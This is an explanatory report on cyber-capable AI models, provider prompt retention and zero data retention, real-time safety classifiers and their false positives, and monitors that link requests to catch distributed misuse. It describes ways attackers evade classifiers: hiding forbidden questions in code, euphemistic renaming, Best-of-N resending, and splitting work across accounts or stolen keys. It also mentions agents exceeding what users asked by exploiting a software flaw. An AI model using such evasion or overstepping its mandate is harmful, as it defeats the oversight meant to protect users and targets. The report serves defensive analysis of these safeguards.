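# Cyber-capable AI models and the retention of prompts to detect novel attacks

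## Cyber-capable models and the records that providers keep

A cyber-capable AI model, usually a large language model, can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so each text a customer sends (the prompt) and each reply (the output) passes through the provider's systems. The provider can keep a copy or discard it after sending the reply.

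A provider that keeps copies of prompts can search them for attacks, including attacks spread over so many requests that no single one looks wrong. Banks and law firms, whose prompts may contain client secrets, would rather have no copies outside their control, and many such customers signed up under an arrangement that promised this, called zero data retention (ZDR). These aims came into conflict in June 2026, when Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models. In August, OpenAI previewed a monitoring method that would preserve ZDR, and Anthropic announced its own version within weeks. How much weight to give detection or confidentiality depends on what the models can do and what the records contain.

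### Dual use

Security specialists call a capability dual-use when it serves both defence and attack. For example, a prompt might contain the source code of a file-sharing program and ask the model to find a flaw that would let an outsider take control of the machine, then write a short program that demonstrates it. The software's maintainer has good reason to send this prompt, because a working demonstration proves that the flaw is real and can be run again after the repair to check whether the repair holds. An intruder who has noticed the same software on a company's server has as much reason to send the identical prompt, and would receive the same answer. The two differ in what they do next, which happens outside the conversation.

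The maintainer could add a line of explanation ("I look after this project"), but the intruder could type the same line. To tell the two apart, a provider has to know who holds the account or what else the account has been used to request. It can learn some of this by vetting customers and more by keeping records of earlier requests.

Refusing every such request would be simple but would hurt defenders. Anthropic sells a flaw-finding tool, Claude Security. A footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* says that Claude Opus 4.7 blocks requests that suggest high-risk cyber work, and invites organisations whose legitimate work may be blocked to join a verification programme. So the company expected its safeguards to block some of the customers it was selling to. It also expected the problem to grow. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic launches dedicated Claude Security platform to public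 beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic described current models as already very good at finding flaws and predicted that the next generation would be especially good at exploiting them autonomously.

In June, Anthropic released the next generation in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners and Claude Fable 5 for general sale. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the two share one underlying model and that Fable 5 has added safeguards, particularly in the cyber and biological domains.

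### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skill in two ways. The simpler one uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, succeeded 73% of the time.

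Such puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones", on which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

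Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts). The stronger sign of progress came from the institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new product, because a developer can improve a model that testers have already assessed.

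OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts in the May results and 2 of 10 in an earlier test. In that earlier test it scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (The 68.6% and the 73% above are separately reported AISI averages for the same model, so a difference of a few points means little.) Sceptics have used the parity against Anthropic. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, includes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens the idea that one company had something uniquely dangerous, but it isn't reassuring about the models themselves, since it means that two companies had reached the same level.

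A better reason for caution is that AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attack begins after the intruder has gained access, as AISI acknowledged in July. Six successes out of ten show that a model can take over a poorly guarded network from inside, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against a bank whose staff monitor its logs overnight.

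Results from September narrow that gap somewhat. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber security, the first time any of its models had reached that level of its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, has also measured Astra's performance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in a suite that uses real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so it is not a wholly independent check.

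No provider's records cover everyone who might use a model's cyber skills, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where no company sees the prompts. In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI found a narrower gap by July 2026, but warned that the narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Attackers can still use the strongest models only through a provider.

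### The path of a request

Most businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's. Tracing a request shows where the provider can inspect the text and where it might store the text.

The request arrives with a key, a secret string that identifies a paying account and usually one part of it, called a "project" at OpenAI and a "workspace" at Anthropic. The provider looks up the settings that apply, including those on storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that its API rejects a request for Fable 5 at this stage if the organisation or workspace does not permit retention. Because a key identifies an account and not a person, a request made with a stolen key looks to the provider like one from the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some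 of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen credentials, which it finds hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The next control is the real-time classifier, an automated check that runs on a request or its output while the provider is serving it and can stop the exchange immediately. ZDR does not switch it off, because the check needs no stored copy of the text.

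If the request passes, the model processes it. Encryption in transit protects the prompt from eavesdroppers, but the provider's machines have to decrypt it before the model can work on it. When a customer repeatedly sends the same long document, the provider can save the model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. OpenAI may hold these in encrypted form on the processing machines for up to 24 hours, even for ZDR customers. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI is also testing private inference, a method that would hide prompts and outputs from the company during processing. The method was in alpha, an early trial stage, in November 2026.

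The provider then returns the output to the customer and writes its records. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds. It keeps abuse monitoring logs to enforce its rules, and these may contain the prompt, the response and derived data such as the classifier's result. Application state is data stored for the customer's use, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file that a later request will need. The maintainer and the intruder leave log entries with the same text, so the provider could tell them apart only from the surrounding entries, and only if it has kept them.

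### What stays behind, and who can read it

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. How long it keeps application state depends on the feature. The main interface for generating responses stores them for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Saved conversations remain until the customer deletes them.

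Anthropic states in its API guide that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for covered models, which it has designated as needing extra safeguards and for which it requires 30 days of retention. But the ordinary workspace setting in the same guide is called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", and customers without special arrangements have to consult a separate commercial policy. Those customers therefore cannot assume that Anthropic keeps nothing. Some features also have their own retention periods. Requests submitted in bulk are kept for 29 days, and uploaded files have no automatic limit unless the customer sets one.

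Where the retained text is kept can also depend on the cloud company through which a customer buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service, the cloud provider processes the data, and the text that Anthropic requires customers to retain for covered models stays in that provider's environment.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations of covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI offers exclusion from human review as a special arrangement, which implies that its staff may read ordinary logs.

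### Zero data retention and its four promises

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing the request, apart from stated exceptions. It is a business arrangement that customers have to apply for, and consumer subscriptions have never included it. At Anthropic, each organisation within a larger account needs its own approval. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs but lets customers use features that store application state.

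Customers can easily trigger some of the exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) by accident. Anthropic does not block features that need storage under a ZDR arrangement, and it treats a developer who uploads a file through its file service as having opted out of ZDR for that file. If an automated system flags a session, Anthropic may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, regardless of the customer's arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for a given model, with advance written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep any content its classifiers flag on that model and let staff read it.

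Much of the public argument about retention runs together four promises that can each hold without the others.

The most common promise providers make about customer data, and the least demanding, is not to train on it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic requires express permission. Both promises also apply to customers whose prompts the provider stores for a month, so a hospital cannot tell from either promise where its records are.

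A provider that promises no human will read stored text can still scan it with software. Under OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, the company stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "Our employees can't see it" does not mean the company's systems can't, because software has to decrypt the text to scan it.

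Deleting records on a fixed date limits how long they pose a risk. OpenAI's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, whereas the "at least 30 days" in Anthropic's *Covered Models* is a minimum, followed by automatic deletion unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer retention. Customers whose work looks suspicious to a classifier have the most to lose from longer retention, and many of them will be security researchers.

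Only a promise to store nothing makes later reading and deletion dates irrelevant, because nothing remains to read, delete or steal from the provider's servers. This conflicts with safety monitoring because the provider lacks the records it would need to compare today's request with last week's. The promise's effect also depends on whose storage it covers. Under the systems that both companies have since built, the provider stores nothing and the customer keeps the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out that this kind of zero retention does not mean that no record exists.

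The bans on storage and human reading under zero data retention (ZDR) have one exception, for possible child sexual abuse material. American law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them, and if a classifier detects possible material, the company keeps the image for manual review, even for ZDR customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) includes this exception in a footnote to the ZDR promise. The exception is narrow because the check can work on a single image, without any history. Attacks on computer systems often have no such single item for a provider to detect.

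### Timeline, June to November 2026

- 9 June: Anthropic's 30-day rule takes effect, and the company designates Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as covered models.
- 19 August: OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing, automated monitoring across related requests that keeps the text from its staff.
- 1 September: Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, and offers eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it is ready.
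- 22 September: reported start of OpenAI's rollout of Private Safety Processing. By late November OpenAI lists it in its API guide as an option for ZDR customers.
- 9 November: Anthropic designates Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as covered models, so the 30-day requirement extends to them.
- 23 November: Anthropic opens the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. As Metz reports, the 30 days remain, but customers can now keep the data on their own cloud services.

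## Checking one request at a time and the false positives it produces

Real-time classifiers run whether or not the provider keeps records, and most customers notice them only when one blocks a legitimate request. The rate of these false positives also matters for retention, because Anthropic cited reducing them as one reason for keeping prompts for 30 days.

### From text to score to action

A real-time classifier is usually a smaller AI model that runs beside the main one and estimates how likely an exchange is to help someone do harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build theirs. They began with a plain-language list, which they call a constitution, of what the main model may and may not help with. For example, it permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals but prohibited helping to purify restricted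 ones. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers for the entries. The researchers made more samples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the main model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

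The scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent work. Sharma and colleagues tested many thresholds and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on wrong refusals. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

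A classifier can also fail because it reads too little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the words of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking program and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that read nothing else. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with its prompt.

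On Claude Fable 5, the checks cover everything the main model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and saved memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* points out. For example, an analyst who asks for a summary of a web page about an attack could be blocked because of the page's text. The checks don't cover requests that the same account made in other conversations.

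When a request scores above the threshold, the provider can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model, or add instructions that steer the main model towards a safer answer. Anthropic has added such instructions when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware.

### The fallback on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than an outright refusal.

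A fallback makes each false positive less harmful, so the provider can tolerate more of them. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) when the model was released that the company expected to block some benign requests at first.

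Flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, while cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the same block because the original request is still part of the conversation. The API doesn't switch models unless the developer has set it up to. Without that setup, the customer's software receives an ordinary success code and a stop reason, and a carelessly written program could mistake the response for a finished answer.

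At launch Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts both correct and mistaken triggers, and Anthropic did not say how many were mistaken. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity that a safeguard wrongly flags. It implies only that mistaken triggers occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average.

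The ceiling is a poor guide to any particular customer's experience. A long session with a single fallback counts the same as one in which every request fell back. The average also includes sessions unrelated to security, such as those asking for help with a spreadsheet. If security work made up 2% of sessions and every one of those fell back, the average could still be below 5%. Independent testers found fallbacks concentrated in this way. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, fallback rates on Fable 5 varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, so several organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

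The figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. In July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers sort requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
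| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Anthropic concedes that this work differs from a crime only in who does it and with what authority. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a penetration tester, it is therefore working as intended, and Anthropic need not count the block as a false positive. The tester still can't use the model, even though the client has authorised the work in writing. A company could report a very low false-positive rate by its own definition while blocking almost every professional in the field.

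Anthropic has published several later figures, but none is a false-positive rate for cyber requests. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That figure again counts all triggers, not only false positives, and Anthropic did not give the starting level.

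Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026: biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Cyber security is not among them, so its false-positive rate must be higher. Anthropic also tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

### Security workers whose requests are stopped

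Complaints began before Fable 5, when Anthropic put similar blocks on its Opus models. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program git. The tool refused and referred him to a form. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* covered a wave of similar reports. Users who aren't blocked have nothing to report, so these accounts show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are.

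A false positive can make a whole conversation unusable. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker, who was using Claude to develop exploits, got the same error each time he tried to resume one of several sessions. If the classifier flags something earlier in a conversation, even a simple follow-up can fail, and the researcher has to start over. Exploit development depends on what the researcher and the model have already worked out about the target, so the lost conversation may be worth more than the blocked reply.

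Some blocked users had nowhere to appeal. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user says they applied to Anthropic for an exemption and were told to ask Cursor, which had no procedure for it. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to enterprise customers first. Vetting can lift many blocks, but Anthropic warns in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that even approved users may be refused help with work their approval covers.

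Wrongly blocking requests also pushes honest users towards methods that look dishonest. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) predicted that the first document security teams would share about the model would be a list of prompts that get around the fallback. If that is right, some defenders will send jailbreak prompts, which will make them harder for a monitoring system to distinguish from attackers.

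Anthropic could in principle reduce wrong blocks by hiding its safeguards. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and produce very few false positives. It launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards for some requests outside cyber and biology, but within days it apologised and made them visible, because customers ought to know when a safeguard has changed the answer.

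### What published tests have found

Anthropic's classifier papers give error rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for software. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any forbidden question in a field. About 183 people took part actively, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None got answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a usable product.

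The researchers then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and needed less computation. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased computation by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. A broader list of forbidden subjects affects more innocent conversations, and Fable 5's classifiers cover a great deal of ordinary security work.

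Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying outside testers to attack each one. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-style design, separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
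| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves compute by first checking traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model does those calculations anyway. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement on Opus 5, where cyber requests fall back less often than on Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

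The cost figures are more reliable than the ranking by strength. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it were no stronger than the 2025-style design, they would still have found one or none in that time about 15% of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that pairs a small classifier with a larger one, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The refusal rates come from a month in which the final system scored live traffic without acting on it, and they count correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. All the researchers work for Anthropic.

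### Why rare attacks produce mostly false flags

Even a low error rate can leave a provider with far more false flags than true ones, because nearly all of its customers are honest. The share of activity that is malicious is called the base rate.

Suppose that a provider serves 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 attacks and about 100,000 innocent sessions. A flagged session has less than one chance in a thousand of being an attack. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of attacks that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

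*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising *t* from 95% to 100% catches five more attacks. Cutting *f* to a tenth removes 90,000 innocent sessions from the flags, but even then only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. If the 0.05% refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system held for whole sessions, the provider would have 5,000 flags, at most 100 of them correct.

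Frequent false positives may be tolerable if a flag only sends the request to a fallback model, since a wrongly flagged customer still gets an answer from a decent model, but not if flags lead to account suspensions or staff investigations. At ten minutes a case, staff would need nearly 17,000 hours to investigate 100,000 flags.

If a second stage examined only the flagged sessions and kept 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about 86 attacks and 100 innocent sessions would remain. Nearly half of the remaining cases would be real, and reviewing all 186 would take about 31 hours. However, the system would miss 14 or 15 attacks instead of five. To get down to 100 false flags without a second stage, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions.

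### What stored records add to the second stage

The example's weak point is its assumption that the second stage can discard 99.9% of the false flags. That is possible only if the second stage and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with a classifier's. But a second stage that reads the same text cannot tell the maintainer from the intruder, because their requests are identical.

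Stored records supply different evidence. The second stage can check whether the account has spent months repairing the program in question, or whether it asked an hour earlier how to find companies that run it. (The same records also allow evidence to build up over many requests, none of which a classifier would have flagged.)

Records of past mistakes can also improve the classifier. When a reviewer decides that a flagged session was harmless, that session becomes a training example of the kind the classifier gets wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless examples from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that examples closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers. Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the data it retains under the 30-day rule, or to use it for anything unrelated to safety, which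 seems to allow training classifiers on it.

A provider also needs data to test a new threshold before adopting it. With a month of stored traffic, it can apply the threshold to past sessions, see which ones would be newly flagged, and have reviewers judge them. If it stores no text, it can still score live traffic without acting on the scores and count the flags, but it can't check later which flags were wrong.

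Retaining prompts also helps with appeals. Fintable (2026) reproduces a letter in which Anthropic invites vetted security workers to report suspected false positives on a form and promises to review the specific block. If the provider has kept the record, its reviewer can see what the customer sent and what came before it, instead of relying on the customer's own version, which an attacker could clean up.

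However, much of this does not require a provider to keep everyone's prompts. Every false positive is a flagged session, and Anthropic can keep flagged sessions even under zero data retention. A customer who appeals can attach the request. General retention adds the traffic that no classifier flagged, including context from other sessions, the ordinary work needed to test a threshold, and attacks that the classifier missed. The argument that general retention reduces false positives is therefore stronger for context and testing than for retraining on known mistakes or for appeals.

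No provider appears to have published how much retention lowers its false positives. Anthropic named this purpose when it announced the 30-day rule, but gave no figure then or in its later explanation of the rule for customers. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks came after the rule took effect, but Anthropic attributed it to a rewritten constitution, advice from experts and new training data, and did not mention retained prompts. A provider could measure the effect without much difficulty by running its second stage twice over the same flagged sessions, once with the surrounding records and once without. It could then report how many innocent customers each run cleared for the same number of attacks caught.

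## Detecting attacks spread over many requests

Anthropic's main argument for retention is that checking requests one at a time would miss some attacks, however accurate the check. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August 2026 risk report in which the company said it believed its 30-day rule was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The argument holds only if the evidence of an attack lies in how the requests relate to each other, and if the provider needs the stored text, rather than a count or a score, to detect it.

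### What a defender sees

Some attackers resend a refused prompt with small changes, hoping that one version will get through. Anthropic cites Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variants. A classifier that stopped 99% of them would still let through about three in 300. Honest users also get occasional refusals, so a defender learns more from the long run of near-identical, mostly refused requests than from any single one. If the variants arrive close together, either a day's records or a count of refusals per account, which holds no text, is enough to reveal the run.

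If an attacker divides an operation into harmless-looking tasks, the model refuses none of them, so counting refusals won't reveal the operation. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Administrators ask all of these questions, but a defender would worry if one account asked them in that order about a company it had no connection with.

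A provider can detect stolen business credentials by a change in how they are used, such as when a key used for months to process invoices is then used to probe other companies' networks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a hacktivist who used only stolen keys for a month and mixed his traffic with that of their owners. To notice the change, a provider needs a record of the owner's normal use, although times, volumes and types of task may be enough.

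Attackers divide the work among coordinated accounts. Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian news report, gives Anthropic's figures for a distillation campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba: more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026. A single busy company could plausibly generate the average of about 43,000 exchanges per account, but the accounts stand out because thousands of them behaved alike.

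An AI agent sometimes carries out an attack that its user didn't intend. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions agents that go beyond what their users asked, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Checking the user's prompt finds nothing because the prompt is innocent. The evidence is in what the agent did afterwards, possibly over several sessions.

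### From stored requests to an opened case

Cross-request detection lets a person investigate such patterns. The intruder from the earlier example, for instance, wants to find a flaw in a file-sharing program.

1. The system stores each prompt and output with the time, the key and the real-time classifier's score. The records may lie with the provider or, in newer arrangements, with the customer.
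2. It links records that probably have the same source. A shared key or account is the simplest link. Closely similar wording is a weaker one.
3. It summarises the linked records. A large company can send more text in a month than a model can read at once, so a model first reduces each session to a line or two.
4. It scores the group. A model estimates how likely the summaries are to describe one harmful project. The intruder asked for a flaw, then for a way to find companies that run the program, then for the traces that a failed login leaves. Together these score higher than any of them would alone, because a maintainer rarely needs a list of other people's servers.
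5. If the score passes a threshold, the system opens a case. In Anthropic's newest version, according to Pogorelec, a "Safety Case" contains neither prompts nor responses, and the customer's security team can load it into its own alert system.
6. People investigate and act. They may suspend an attacker's account, cancel a stolen key, warn a victim, restrict an agent's permissions or dismiss the case.

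A high score justifies a closer look but does not prove misuse. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), which proposed this kind of analysis for cloud customers, warned that patterns of use would often only indicate possible misuse.

The other steps in detecting these attacks depend on linking related requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender that reviews a buffer of each user's past queries and blocks the user once there is enough evidence. This defender needs a stable identifier for each user, and the paper acknowledges that attackers may change accounts. A system can instead link requests across accounts by their content, but it then risks grouping strangers who happen to be working on the same thing.

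### How suspicion adds up

An invented example shows how much linking matters. Let 1 in 100,000 accounts belong to an attacker, and let attackers be twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account is malicious. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so they start at 1 to 99,999. After *n* linked requests they are 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 99,999, and the probability of misuse is

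2<sup>*n*</sup> / (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 99,999).

| What the provider can link | Requests in the group | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | 1 | 0.002% |
| One of five unlinked accounts that share 20 requests | 4 | 0.016% |
| One account sending a request every two days, with a 30-day window | 15 | about 25% |
| One account, all 20 requests kept | 20 | about 91% |

No provider would act on a 0.002% probability of an attack, but opening a case at 91% is easy to defend. Splitting the same 20 requests over five accounts leaves each group with a probability of about 1 in 6,250, too low to justify a reviewer's time.

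The provider could do this arithmetic without storing any text, by keeping one number per account, doubling it whenever a suspicious request arrived, and deleting the prompt immediately. This works only because the example fixes in advance how much evidence each request provides. In practice, that depends on the account's other requests. A question about failed logins is weak evidence alone, but stronger if the account has already asked for a flaw in the same program. If the provider has deleted the text, it can't revise the score.

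The doubling also assumes that each request is independent evidence, but real requests seldom are. A tester hired by a company to probe its defences asks all 20 questions for the same reason. The first shows that this person does security work, so the other 19 are unsurprising. If the first request doubles the odds but each later one multiplies them by only 1.5, then 20 linked requests give about 4% instead of 91%. Requests from separate accounts can also share a cause. When a flaw in a popular program makes the news, thousands of administrators ask about it within days, and a system that groups requests by subject will find a large, suspicious-looking cluster with no attacker in it.

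A sound system therefore has to look for different kinds of evidence and give little weight to more of the same.

### Tests of monitors that read sequences

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested linking activity across accounts. Its system starts with a conventional monitor that scores one conversation at a time. It then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and adds it to the nearest group. It discards exact duplicates. When the sum of a group's highest scores passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Because the system compares each new request with group averages instead of every earlier conversation, about 99% of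 traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations. At 100 harmless conversations to each harmful one, the cross-account system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and the conventional monitor caught 55%, with both refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At ten to one, the cross-account system caught between 81% and 87%, against 75% for the conventional monitor at a similar false-positive rate. The cross-account system's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of either simulation. Because attacks are so rare, a system that wrongly refuses 1.47% of harmless conversations is too inaccurate to refuse customers on its own, but its scores could help choose which groups to examine.

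The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, as one would expect if later messages mostly repeated information from earlier ones. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because people who develop jailbreaks reuse variants even after changing accounts.

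Monitors also detect these attacks better when they read the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 1,165 conversations, half of which split a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. It measured AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A monitor that read only the current reply scored 0.90, and one that read everything so far scored 0.96. When each was allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%.

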